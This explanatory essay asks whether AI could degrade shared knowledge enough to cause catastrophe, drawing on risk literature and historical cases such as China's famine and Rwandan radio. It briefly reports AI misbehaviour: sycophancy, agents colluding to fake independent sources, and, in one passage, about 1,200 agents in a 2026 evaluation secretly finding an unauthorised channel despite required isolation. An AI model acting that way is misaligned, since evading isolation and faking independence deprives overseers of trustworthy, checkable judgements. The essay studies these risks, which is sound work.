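# Could AI damage shared knowledge badly enough to cause a catastrophe?

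## What the claim is and the terms needed to judge it

Epistemic degradation is a lasting decline in a society's ability to form accurate beliefs, correct its errors and act on what it knows. Some AI risk researchers argue that AI systems could cause this decline, because people increasingly use them to read, write, search and get advice. They also argue that the damage could become severe enough to contribute to a catastrophe. A society that can no longer establish what is happening to it may recognize a danger too late, or fail to agree on what to do about it.

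The claim depends on four steps, and a person can accept one and reject the next. First, AI has to change how people form their beliefs. Second, that change has to make society as a whole worse at finding things out, which doesn't necessarily happen when some people believe more false things. Third, the damage has to last, because an error that scientists or journalists correct within a year suggests that society can still correct its mistakes. Finally, the damage has to kill a very large number of people, either directly or by making another danger worse.

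### How the claim developed

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues described an early version of this worry in a 2020 report on "epistemic security". By this they meant protecting the processes through which a society produces, spreads and judges reliable information. They worried that without reliable information, the members of a democracy could not act together in a crisis such as a pandemic.

*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) extended the worry from technology already in use, namely social media recommendation algorithms and models that generate convincing text and images, to future persuasion tools that tailor an argument to a single listener. Such tools could cause harm even if nobody intends it. If many groups each use them for their own cause, people may splinter into communities that hardly exchange ideas. Once everyone knows that the tools are in use, they also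 have a reason to trust every source a little less.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists "eroded epistemics" among eight speculative hazards that could contribute to existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. The main text describes this hazard in one sentence, which says that humanity might become less rational because of a flood of misinformation or highly persuasive, manipulative AI systems. The list also includes "enfeeblement", in which people delegate so many important functions to machines that they lose know-how and humanity can no longer govern itself. Later writers often treat the two together, since people who stop thinking for themselves are also less able to notice when someone misleads them.

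Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* develops the idea through a set of scored stories. Martin began with a 2019 survey that asked researchers to estimate probabilities for five kinds of AI disaster and for a category labelled "Other". The median respondent gave "Other" 20%, and respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 on a scale of 7. Among many other things, Martin found that respondents had written about the gradual erosion of values, institutions and human capabilities under "Other". He included this in a category he named "decay", which covers structural failures that leave civilisation more fragile without a single destructive war or dramatic takeover.

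Epistemic breakdown is a major part of one of his decay scenarios, "Misaligned Metrics". Many AI companies compete with no clear leader, so they rush unreliable products to market. News aggregators sometimes invent stories and medical systems misdiagnose patients, but people keep using the products because they are cheap and usually convenient. Propagandists exploit the same systems. AI safety becomes a partisan issue in the United States, and rival factions in government push inconsistent rules and funding priorities. Misinformation slows science and government until a coordinated response to any problem, including the faults of the AI systems, is no longer realistic.

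Martin scored this scenario 7 out of 10 for plausibility and 2 out of 10 for severity, on a scale where 10 means certain existential catastrophe. The scores assume a particular background world ten to twenty years ahead and, as he acknowledges, are based on initial intuition and judgement. He rated decay as a whole as highly plausible and moderate to low in severity, with the main exception being scenarios in which dangerous weapons spread. Scenarios centred on what he calls "epistemic capture" did not seem very dangerous to him by themselves, but he thought they could be significant risk factors for other disasters.

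Since then, catalogues of AI risk have regularly included the idea under various names. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls it "epistemic erosion" and classes it as a risk that accumulates. It describes erosion as a gradual weakening of the systems that form, check and distribute knowledge, unlike censorship and propaganda, which work through identifiable mechanisms. It attributes some of the erosion to actors who deliberately pollute the information environment, and the subtler part to ordinary pressures and incentives for which no one in particular is to blame. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 international experts, includes the "loss of consensus reality" among its risks.

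### The claim in its 2026 form

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) brought these strands together. Its thirty authors include Seger, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and several psychologists and political scientists who run experiments on persuasion. They use "epistemic risks" to mean threats to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy. They argue that these risks arise because AI is becoming part of the infrastructure people use to think and make sense of the world together. They name three main mechanisms.

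Persuasion and manipulation is the most familiar of them. People can use AI to manipulate voters or customers, radicalise others, or escalate a conflict. The category also includes harm that nobody planned, such as risks to users' mental health and sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. People have done this since they first had writing, and later with calculators. Yang and colleagues say that AI enables offloading in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies, with a risk of cognitive decline. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how people could eventually depend completely on AI agents as the experts in fields that humans mostly no longer understand.

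The remaining mechanism is the feedback loop, either between people and AI systems or among AI systems alone. For example, an AI system reports a piece of news, other AI systems take in the report and spread it further, and in time AI systems learn partly from their own output. *AI Epistemic Risks* argues that such loops narrow the range of ideas that people and machines draw on. It says the loops are already driving homogenisation, in which people's opinions, writing or ideas become more alike, and may also lead to fragmentation. Both can happen at once if people become more alike within each group while the groups become more different from each other.

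The paper's larger claim is that the mechanisms probably amplify one another, so that the risk compounds. For example, a person who has lost the habit of checking answers is easier to persuade, and the persuasive text that reaches them may later be used to train another system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a similar loop in which people who lose confidence in information generally also lose confidence in those who verify it, so verification becomes less effective when society needs it more.

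The claim is about risk and is not a forecast. The authors write about what AI "can" do and what "may" follow. Pointing out that society can still establish facts is therefore not enough to refute them, and they don't need to predict when it will lose that ability. They do need evidence that each mechanism operates and that the effects could add up to something serious. They also read the same evidence as a sign that AI could improve how people form beliefs to an unprecedented degree, though they do not expect that to happen by default. They consider the problem urgent because humanity's ability to deal with other dangers, whether or not these come from AI, may depend on the resilience of its epistemic institutions, which are the bodies and practices that produce, check and correct shared knowledge, such as science, courts, the press, statistics offices and elections.

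### Catastrophe, direct cause and risk factor

A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of a million deaths or more. The COVID-19 pandemic, which killed several million people, was a catastrophe. A stolen election, however grave, is not one unless it leads to something that kills on that scale. This threshold is a convention, and it is far lower than the one much of the literature uses. Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned with permanent damage to humanity's prospects, and Martin scored his scenarios against the same standard. A scenario he scored low for severity could therefore still be a catastrophe as defined here, although he did not expect "Misaligned Metrics" to cause mass death on the scale of a major conventional war.

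A direct cause produces a catastrophe without needing a separate danger to occur, while a risk factor makes catastrophes from other causes more likely or worse. For example, a pan of oil left on a hot stove can directly cause a house fire. A smoke alarm with a dead battery doesn't start fires, but it puts the family in more danger from the pan, the wiring and the candles.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the term "risk factor" its current place in the study of large-scale risk in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His leading example is war between great powers, which would probably not end humanity but could push states to build worse weapons and wreck the cooperation they need against other threats. Ord measures a risk factor's contribution as the difference between the current probability of an existential catastrophe and what that probability would be if the factor were at its minimum. The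 same calculation works for any threshold of harm. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century is 10%, and that it would be 7% in a society whose institutions for finding things out were in excellent order. The poor state of those institutions then contributes three percentage points, even if no one could ever trace a particular disaster to them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a formula from hazard analysis that shows where such a contribution can enter:

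Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

The multiplication signs indicate only that the terms interact, so the formula is a way to organise one's thoughts, not a calculation. In a pandemic, the virus is the hazard. If officials cannot get accurate case counts, people keep gathering in places where the virus is spreading, and exposure rises. If many people refuse a vaccine that works because they no longer believe anyone who recommends it, vulnerability rises. If the public cannot tell emergency messages from fakes, the ability to cope falls. Epistemic degradation makes the outbreak deadlier in all these ways without changing the virus. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about military crises, economic shocks and infrastructure failures. It concludes that analysts should look at how bad information affects coordination and response, because the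 quantity of synthetic content is a poor measure of harm.

Epistemic degradation would be a direct cause of catastrophe only if lost or false knowledge led to mass death without a virus or other outside threat. For instance, a government might starve its own population by acting on a false theory that nobody dares to correct. Researchers disagree about whether AI's effects on shared knowledge could cause a catastrophe directly or would mainly be a risk factor.

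### How much a piece of evidence should change a belief

A society can lose its grip on the truth without anyone believing a particular lie, if the evidence on which people rely loses its force. Statisticians measure that force with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, one chance for the claim against nine chances against it. The rule for updating a belief is then a single multiplication:

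Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose one in ten wells in a district is contaminated, so the odds that a household's well is contaminated are 1 to 9. The household tests its water with a strip that turns red for 80% of contaminated wells and 10% of clean ones, and the strip turns red. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Multiplying the original odds by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, which is a probability of about 47%. The household would be wise to stop drinking the water until it knows more.

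Suppose the manufacturer ships a bad batch that still turns red in 80 of every 100 contaminated wells, but also in 40 of every 100 clean ones. The ratio falls to 2, the odds of contamination after a red strip are 2 to 9, and the probability is only about 18%. The strips detect contamination as well as before, but a red result is weaker evidence of it because clean wells now produce that result more often. If clean wells turned the strips red as often as contaminated wells do, the ratio would be 1 and the household would learn nothing from the test.

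A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If two good strips both turn red, the odds are multiplied by 8 twice and go from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of about 88%. But if both strips come from one faulty batch and tend to err on the same wells, the second red result multiplies the odds by much less than 8, and a household that multiplies by 8 again will be far too confident.

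AI might weaken shared knowledge through mass persuasion, sycophancy, homogenised opinion, dependence on AI answers and the loss of trusted evidence. Society's reliance on a few AI companies could magnify all of these.

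## False beliefs and failing institutions

AI could give people false beliefs about particular questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe. It could also damage the institutions that find and correct such mistakes. The difference matters because every society is always wrong about many things, and most of its errors do limited harm if they are eventually corrected.

An institution can suffer damage without anyone acquiring a false belief about the matter at hand. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a government agency that asks the public to comment on its plans. The agency verifies every commenter's identity, so nobody can pose as many people. But officials have long treated a well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knows and cares about the subject. Once most people have AI write their letters, a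 well-argued letter becomes much weaker evidence of this, and officials can misjudge what the public wants even though every letter comes from a real citizen.

### How a society corrects an error

Correcting an error takes five steps. Someone must notice the error, be able to report it, and be heard. Others must then check the claim, and the people in charge must change the decision. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that a group can be reliable even if its members make errors, as long as it can find and correct them.

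An error goes unnoticed when nobody can check the belief against the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes a difficulty that the philosopher John Hardwig saw in large physics experiments. Each specialist knows one part of the apparatus or one kind of calculation and takes everyone else's work on trust, so no one fully understands the evidence for the result. Only a few people may be able to spot a mistake in one part. If they leave, or start getting their answers from the same source as everyone else, the mistake can remain indefinitely.

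People who do notice a problem may keep quiet. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi (2021) imagines three engineers who look after a dam. All three know the same two good reasons to think it will hold. There are also three equally good reasons to think it will collapse this year, but each engineer knows only one of them. Each therefore counts two reasons against one and reasonably concludes that the dam is safe. The town has a lot invested in the dam and makes life unpleasant for doubters, so none of the engineers sees any point in mentioning a worry that seems outweighed. If they pooled what they know, they would count three reasons against two and evacuate the town. In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, Joshi argues that if people are made to suffer for sharing evidence against a claim, the evidence in circulation is probably lopsided, which gives everyone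 else a reason to be less sure of the claim.

A discovery or warning can be public and still go unnoticed. Hu (2026), in *When Errors Become Consensus, Science's Self-Correction Can No Longer Keep Up*, mentions Gregor Mendel, whose correct account of heredity was in print for thirty-five years before scientists took much notice. A large volume of material makes this worse, because officials and editors can read only so much. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local offices so many requests for public records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents. The activists did not need AI for this, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that with AI one person can now produce many distinct, plausible submissions at almost no cost.

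Checking a claim is worth little if the checkers share the original mistake. Törnberg warns that AI agents that look separate may run on the same underlying model and repeat its errors. He suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before it sees the others'. Constant communication may also make people's judgements too similar. In a mathematical model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, scientists who shared results with only two neighbours were the most likely to eventually agree on the right hypothesis. When everyone shared with everyone, the community sometimes settled permanently on the wrong one. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes later work in which the advantage of limited sharing almost vanished when the community was larger or the hypotheses differed more in their chances of success.

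Finally, experts may reject a claim while other people go on using it. In 2008 a journal retracted a trial of omega-3 supplements for a lung disease because of falsified data. Eleven years later, according to research that Hu cites, more than 100 papers, reviews, textbooks and clinical discussions still cited the trial favourably, and almost none mentioned the retraction. Hu adds that retraction notices still largely fail to reach AI systems, which can keep repeating a withdrawn claim.

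The philosopher Helen Longino has proposed four norms for scientific communities that correspond closely to the last four steps. A community needs places for criticism. It has to presume that anyone's view deserves a hearing, though people can lose that standing if they don't respond to criticism. It also needs public standards for judging claims. Finally, its members have to change their beliefs in response to criticism, so publishing objections isn't enough if no one acts on them.

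Correction fails if any of its five steps fails, so small weaknesses add up. If each step works 80% of the time and failures are independent, one attempt succeeds about 33% of the time. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. This is why a society with many newspapers, laboratories and courts can tolerate some bad ones. The extra attempts help much less if they all fail for the same reason.

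### Three imagined societies

Three imagined societies help to distinguish having accurate beliefs from being able to correct false ones. In each, millers start using a cheap new preservative that slowly destroys the liver. Some years later, each society faces a deadly epidemic.

In the mistaken society, most people are wrong about history, diet and the causes of crime, and they think the preservative is safe. But doctors notice the liver failures, a newspaper prints their suspicions, a second hospital examines its own records, and the government bans the preservative. In the epidemic, many people start with foolish ideas about how the disease spreads and drop them as the evidence comes in. People die in both cases because of the delays, but the deaths stop.

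The single-source society has mostly true beliefs, and all of them come from one source that nobody checks. It handles the epidemic best of the three societies because people get good advice and follow it at once. But the source is wrong about the preservative. A doctor who sees an unusual number of liver failures asks the source about the cause and gets a wrong answer, as does the official who reads her report, so everyone keeps eating the bread. Heavy reliance on a few AI companies would move a real society in this direction.

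In the disbelieving society, people refuse to believe anything they haven't seen for themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a similar state, "epistemic learned helplessness", in which people stop looking for the truth because they find it too hard to tell from falsehood. This society's suspicion partly protects it from the preservative, since many people distrust the millers and grind their own grain. But the doctors' warning has no effect on those who do buy flour. In the epidemic, people ignore the case counts and refuse the vaccine until the disease reaches their own street.

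The disbelieving society is the most exposed to catastrophe, because it mishandles any danger that requires many people to act on a warning before they can see the danger themselves. The single-source society fails only when its source is wrong. Suppose each society faces ten great dangers a century, and the single source is wrong about one in twenty. The single-source society would then be unprepared about once every two hundred years, while the disbelieving society might mishandle most of the dangers it faced.

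This ranking depends on how reliable the source is. When the source is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake and nobody is well placed to notice. The single-source society is therefore the most likely of the three to cause a catastrophe by itself, as governments did in some famines. It would be more dangerous than the disbelieving society if its source were often wrong about matters of life and death, or if a ruler controlled that source.

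### When harm outruns correction

An error becomes dangerous when harm accumulates faster than a society can correct the error. How quickly it must do so depends on the harm. Suppose the preservative kills 1,000 people a month. A government that bans it after one year has lost 12,000 people, and one that takes ten years has lost 120,000, still far below a million. Now suppose officials wrongly deny an epidemic in which weekly deaths start at 100 and double every week. If they correct themselves after eight weeks and the deaths stop at once, about 25,500 people have died. After fourteen weeks the total is over 1.6 million, more than sixty times as many, though no epidemic keeps doubling forever.

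A mild error can last a long time without leading to disaster. In 1865 the chemist Justus von Liebig began selling meat extract as a highly nourishing food, on the theory that protein powers the muscles. In the same year two scientists climbed a Swiss mountain on a diet without protein, and their measurements contradicted his theory. According to Hu, Liebig's ideas still shaped research and diets for decades. This was a serious failure to correct an error, but the error was never likely to kill a million people.

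Correction can also fall behind when there are too many claims to check. Fact-checkers who can examine 100 doubtful claims a month will keep up if 90 arrive, but if 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every month, even if the share of false claims stays the same. In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Singh argues that AI produces this kind of oversupply. Feedback loops between people and AI systems may also recirculate errors, and *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models such a loop to find out when it is stable.

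The evidence that errors are entering science faster than they are corrected is stronger for fraud than for AI. Hu cites an analysis of paper mills, which are businesses that mass-produce fraudulent research and add thousands of suspect articles to the literature each year. His claim that AI systems make errors look better established each time they repeat them is plausible, but he doesn't measure how often this happens. AI can also speed up correction. Törnberg notes that AI agents could continuously repeat and re-examine published studies, which few human researchers have the time or incentive to do.

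### AI systems as part of the institutions

Joshi calls a society's picture of the world an "epistemic commons", which its members share as they share the atmosphere. He compares the social pressure that keeps people quiet to pollution. The comparison helps explain why few people correct errors, since, as Hu observes, everyone benefits from an accurate record but almost nobody is rewarded for correcting it.

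*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, considers what happens when AI systems begin to look after this commons. It defines an epistemic AI agent as a system that pursues goals such as finding or evaluating information without sustained human input, and whose actions shape the information environment around it. The definition applies whether or not the system believes anything. In future, such agents might work as scientists, journalists or teachers, or as archivists that determine which records remain easy to find.

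An agent in one of these roles can supply false beliefs and also damage the process for correcting them. An AI reviewer that overlooks a common statistical mistake could let thousands of errors through, whereas a chatbot that gives someone a wrong date adds only one. An AI archivist that buries old records could hide the evidence someone would need to notice a mistake. The paper also warns that several agents might collude to produce content that appears to come from independent sources, and it warns of a possible "verification crisis" in which people no longer know how to decide between competing claims.

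People trust human experts partly because of peer review, careers that reward accuracy and penalties for dishonesty. The paper argues that AI agents need similar support. They should record the evidence behind each conclusion and state what would prove it wrong, and public logs should list the claims they withdraw. One obstacle is that the reasoning an AI system writes out doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The paper also describes possible benefits, such as agents that check facts on a large scale or present the opposing case when a group agrees too readily. Most of this concerns future systems, so the paper explains how the damage could occur but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

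### What common measurements miss

Researchers often measure the state of shared knowledge with surveys of trust, tests of factual knowledge and counts of false posts. The three imagined societies would probably score as follows.

| | Mistaken society | Single-source society | Disbelieving society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of trust | Mixed | Very high | Very low |
| Test of factual knowledge | Poor | Excellent | Poor |
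| Count of false posts | High | Very low | Could be high or low |
| Correction of errors | Usually works | Fails when the source is wrong | Rarely works |

The single-source society scores very well even though it has no defence against its source's mistakes, and the mistaken society is the safest despite looking bad. Trust is useful only when its source deserves it, so a fall in trust is good when a source has become unreliable. A test of factual knowledge measures what people believe on one day, not how they would respond to new evidence. A count of false posts doesn't show how many people read or believed them, or how soon someone corrected them.

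A better measure would track how long an important error survives. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* acknowledges that no one has solved how to measure the health of a society's knowledge, and that a loss of skills may take years to show. It suggests simulating a social network of AI agents in which someone tries to delete the evidence of a historical event, and checking whether the network detects and corrects the attempt. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose testing how well government channels handle a heavy load of submissions. Both tests would examine correction directly, but the simulation is informative only if its agents behave enough like the people and systems they represent.

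### Whether beliefs and institutions can be separated

Institutions consist largely of people's beliefs and habits, which casts doubt on the distinction between false beliefs and failing institutions. A court works only if judges believe they should follow the evidence, witnesses believe they will be punished for lying, and the losing side believes it must comply. On this view, damage to an institution is damage to a particular set of beliefs.

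Philosophers of science also disagree about what it means for a community to know something. Alexander Bird argues that a community's knowledge relies on structures such as libraries and journals, so it does not depend directly on the mental states of individuals. Melinda Fagan denies that the community is a knower over and above its members, but she thinks shared knowledge depends on the relations among them.

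Fagan's view is enough to preserve the distinction. Each engineer at the dam has reasonable beliefs, but the group reaches the wrong conclusion. If the town let them report doubts anonymously, they could reach the right one with the same evidence. Conversely, the philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that scientists who cling unreasonably to a weak theory can help their community, because they keep attention on the facts that only their theory explains. How people exchange and check information therefore matters in ways that a list of each person's beliefs would not show.

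The objection does show that written rules are a poor guide to whether an institution works, because people's habits can change while the rules stay the same. AI systems can also depart from the rules. Törnberg describes a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and developed their own conventions. Anyone who had treated their judgements as independent would have been badly misled.

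False beliefs can also damage institutions, and failing institutions can spread false beliefs. If enough people falsely believe that all judges take bribes, they stop bringing their disputes to court, and the courts can no longer settle them. Correcting the rumour helps if the judges are honest, but if they do take bribes, persuading the public to trust them makes matters worse.

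## Disasters in which collective error killed many people

Mistaken beliefs contributed to some of the worst disasters of the past century. Five cases, none involving AI, help show how: China's famine of 1959–61, South Africa's delay in providing HIV drugs, the Rwandan genocide, the German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941, and the refusal of Covid-19 vaccines. There are rough estimates of how many people died in each disaster. It is harder to estimate how many of those deaths were due to the mistake, but the number is usually much smaller.

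### China's famine of 1959–61

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The state moved peasants into communes and took tens of millions of workers out of farming. Harvests fell and a famine followed, though shortly before it China's leaders had thought they had too much grain. The famine killed more people than any other in history. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) reports estimates from 16.5 to 45 million deaths.

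*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how this belief arose. In 1958 Mao forced colleagues who had urged caution to confess their mistakes, and promoted those who supported him. Local officials then competed to report miraculous harvests. By September one place in Guangdong claimed a rice yield equal to about 450 tonnes per hectare, dozens of times what good land produces today. All twenty-two provinces for which there are figures overstated their 1958 harvest. Jilin exaggerated least, by about 13%, while Shandong reported four times its real output. Mao and his senior colleagues began to worry about what to do with the supposed surplus. In 1959 China planted grain on about 10% less land and exported more grain than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s.

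Villagers and local officials could see the hunger, but error correction failed at the next step, reporting, because an official who reported a bad harvest risked his career. Beijing also had no independent way to check the reports. The state had closed the grain markets, so rising prices couldn't reveal a shortage. It controlled the press, and local officials staged the rural inspection tours for visiting leaders. Purges had removed many of the statisticians who might have produced better figures. In July 1959 Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, raised the possibility of famine. According to Meng and colleagues, he is the only high-level leader known to have done so, and many of the others didn't believe him. Mao dismissed him, and more than ten million people starved the following year.

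Fan and colleagues try to show that the central government did not know about the famine. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, while provincial officials decided how much of the grain they collected to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959 provincial officials were selling more back where the famine was worst, so they evidently knew about it. Beijing did not shift its transfers towards the worst-hit provinces until 1961. This comparison can't fully separate ignorance from indifference, because a government that knew about the hunger but cared more about exports would have moved the grain in much the same way.

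Meng and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much of the death toll this failure explains. They calculate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, rural areas still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, almost three times what people needed to stay alive. But the food was in the wrong places, and death rates were highest in the regions that grew the most food per person.

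Their explanation is that the state fixed each region's quota in advance, usually based on harvests from two or more years earlier, and took a larger share from fertile regions. In their example, a fertile region normally grows 250 tons of grain, a poorer one grows 170, and each needs 100 to subsist. The state sets their quotas at 106 and 29 tons. If both harvests fall by 20%, to 200 and 136 tons, the fertile region keeps only 94 tons and goes hungry, while the poorer one keeps 107.

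Meng and colleagues attribute 32–43% of the famine deaths to this inflexible system. That is between about 5 and 19 million people, using the lowest and highest estimates of the total toll. Lies by officials explain only some of these deaths, because accurate figures would also have reached Beijing too late. The estimate is better read as the number of people who died because the state could not learn about its own harvest in time, whatever the reason.

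Researchers have had more trouble measuring the effect of officials' ambition. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributed about 16% of the deaths in China's Great Leap famine to political radicalism among provincial leaders, which it linked to career incentives. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the paper, issued an *Expression of Concern* stating that the paper may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. The 16% estimate should therefore carry little weight.

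There is other evidence that ambition mattered. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, compared full members of the party's Central Committee with alternate members, who ranked just below them. The gap between the two groups' grain collection was three times as large near the dividing line as on average, which makes sense if officials within reach of promotion tried hardest to please Mao. Liu and Zhou (2019), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, also find that unrealistic targets from the central government led counties to collect too much grain.

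### South Africa's delay in providing HIV drugs

In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki announced that zidovudine, a drug that treats HIV and helps prevent mothers from passing the virus to their babies, was toxic and that his government would not provide it. He then questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. Scientists had by then accepted for years that it does, and randomised trials had shown that the drugs worked. The government restricted the use of nevirapine, another such drug, which its manufacturer had offered for free. It also obstructed a $72 million grant for KwaZulu-Natal province.

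*Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) compares the treatment that patients received with what the country could reasonably have provided. It assumes that a willing government could have treated 5% of those in need in 2000 and 50% by 2005, as drug prices fell and foreign aid increased. In 2005, 320,000 South Africans died of AIDS and 23% of those in need received treatment. This was 27 percentage points below the assumed 50%, and 27% of 320,000 deaths is 86,400. The same calculation for each year from 2000 to 2005 gives a total of 334,300 deaths, or about 19% of the country's AIDS deaths in that period. The paper also estimates that about 35,000 babies were born with HIV infections that could have been prevented.

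The estimated death toll depends mainly on how quickly a willing government could have expanded treatment. It falls to 226,800 if treatment could have reached only 40% of patients by 2005, and rises to 503,300 if it could have reached 70%. The assumed 50% is cautious, since neighbouring Botswana reached 85% and Namibia 71%. The drugs prolong life but do not cure the disease, and Chigwedere and colleagues assume that each treated patient would have gained 6.7 years on average. The estimate therefore counts people who died years too early, many of whom would eventually have died of AIDS.

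Nicoli Nattrass instead compared the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy and supplied the drugs. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* summarises her estimate that about 343,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2007 if the whole country had supplied them at the same rate. Her figure covers a longer period than the other estimate, so it doesn't confirm it exactly, but both suggest that the delay caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

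In South Africa, every step of correction except the last worked. Doctors noticed the problem, researchers published the evidence, campaigners protested, and health authorities around the world checked the claims. The people in charge still would not change the decision. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to lift its restrictions on nevirapine, but by 2005 fewer than 30% of the pregnant women who needed preventive drugs received them.

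### Radio and the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized power and organised the killing of the Tutsi minority. Between half a million and a million people died in about three months. A radio station called RTLM, which hardliners had founded the year before, claimed that Tutsis were conspiring with a rebel army and that killing them was self-defence.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much RTLM, a radio station that incited the Rwandan genocide, increased participation in it. Rwanda's hills can block a radio signal to one village while a similar village nearby gets good reception. Yanagizawa-Drott used software to work out which villages could receive RTLM, then compared how many people from each the authorities later prosecuted for taking part in the violence. Villages with better reception had more participation, while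 reception of another station that did not incite genocide had no such effect. He attributes about 51,000 of roughly 509,000 perpetrators, or 10%, to RTLM.

The station's share of the deaths could be higher than its share of the perpetrators, because militias probably did most of the killing and Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 22,000 of the 77,000 prosecutions for militia violence to the broadcasts. He attributes about 16,000 of these to reception in neighbouring villages, which suggests that a few listeners recruited many others in person.

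The political scientist Straus, in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, doubts that radio was a main driver of the Rwandan genocide. Fewer than 10% of Rwandans owned a radio, though people could listen together, and the signal probably didn't reach large parts of the country where killings took place. He compared several possible broadcast ranges with the dates when violence began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's local districts, and none of the ranges clearly matched the dates. The war crimes tribunal listed only about ten cases in which the radio station RTLM named people or places that attackers then targeted. Straus concludes that the station had a "marginal but real" effect, partly by coordinating local leaders.

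These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the station could have persuaded some people to join the killing without having started it. One person in ten is a plausible size for a marginal but real effect. The weak point in Yanagizawa-Drott's method is that he measured where people could receive the station, not whether they listened. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, describes a later article that questions whether the broadcasts contributed meaningfully to the genocide.

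RTLM's influence came partly from lies about a Tutsi conspiracy and partly from accurately telling listeners that the new government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, so not everyone who responded to the broadcasts was mistaken. Listeners had little chance to check the lies, because few people in the countryside read newspapers and the state-owned station was largely inactive in the opening weeks of the genocide.

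### Stalin's dismissal of warnings in 1941

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 and caught most of the Red Army unprepared, although Stalin had received dozens of warnings from his own spies and from Britain. He believed that Hitler would not start a second war before defeating Britain, and that the British wanted to draw him into the fighting. Barton Whaley argues in *Codeword BARBAROSSA* (1973) that German deception also encouraged Stalin to expect an ultimatum before any attack. When a source in the German air ministry reported in June that preparations for the attack were complete, Stalin wrote an obscenity on the report and called the source a "disinformer".

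The warnings reached Stalin, but the people who should have checked them were afraid of him. David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* (2005) describes how Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, lost his post in 1940 after giving Stalin unwelcome reports. The secret police later shot him. His successor, Filipp Golikov, gave Stalin accurate information about German plans in March 1941, but told him that most reports of an attack that spring were British or German disinformation.

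About 27 million Soviet citizens died in the war, and there is no good estimate of how many would have lived if Stalin had believed the warnings. Because of the surprise, the air force lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day, and the defeats of the first weeks were worse. But the Germans also encircled huge Soviet armies in September and October, when surprise was no longer a factor. The Red Army had other weaknesses, including the loss of many experienced officers in Stalin's purges. Surprise probably explains only a small share of the deaths, but even 4% would be more than a million people.

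The warnings were also less clear at the time than they look now. Some gave dates in the spring that passed without an attack, so Stalin had some reason to distrust later warnings. His worst mistake was to keep his forces from preparing for an attack in case he was wrong.

### Refusal of Covid-19 vaccines

In the Covid-19 pandemic, millions of ordinary people held mistaken beliefs. By the spring of 2021, every adult in the United States could get a free vaccine, and large trials had shown that the vaccines greatly reduced the risk of serious illness. Yet tens of millions of adults remained unvaccinated. Some believed that the vaccines were dangerous or useless, or that the disease was no worse than influenza.

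In *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (*European Journal of Epidemiology*, 2023), Katherine Jia and colleagues compared death rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated adults of similar ages between the end of May 2021 and early September 2022. They estimated that at least 232,000 fewer unvaccinated adults would have died if their death rate had matched that of the vaccinated. That is about half of the roughly 450,000 Covid deaths that the United States recorded in that time.

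The main assumption is that the vaccine accounts for the difference between the two groups. If vaccinated people were also healthier or more careful, the estimate is too high. But it may be too low because it leaves out any infections that the additional vaccinations would have prevented in other people.

False beliefs probably account for a large part of the 232,000 deaths, but the method can't show how large. Some people went unvaccinated for other reasons. Some had trouble getting time off work or reaching a clinic, and some young adults correctly judged that their own risk was small. Researchers had tested the vaccines and regulators had checked the results, so correction failed mostly when people had to listen to the experts and act on what they heard.

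### What the errors did and who made them

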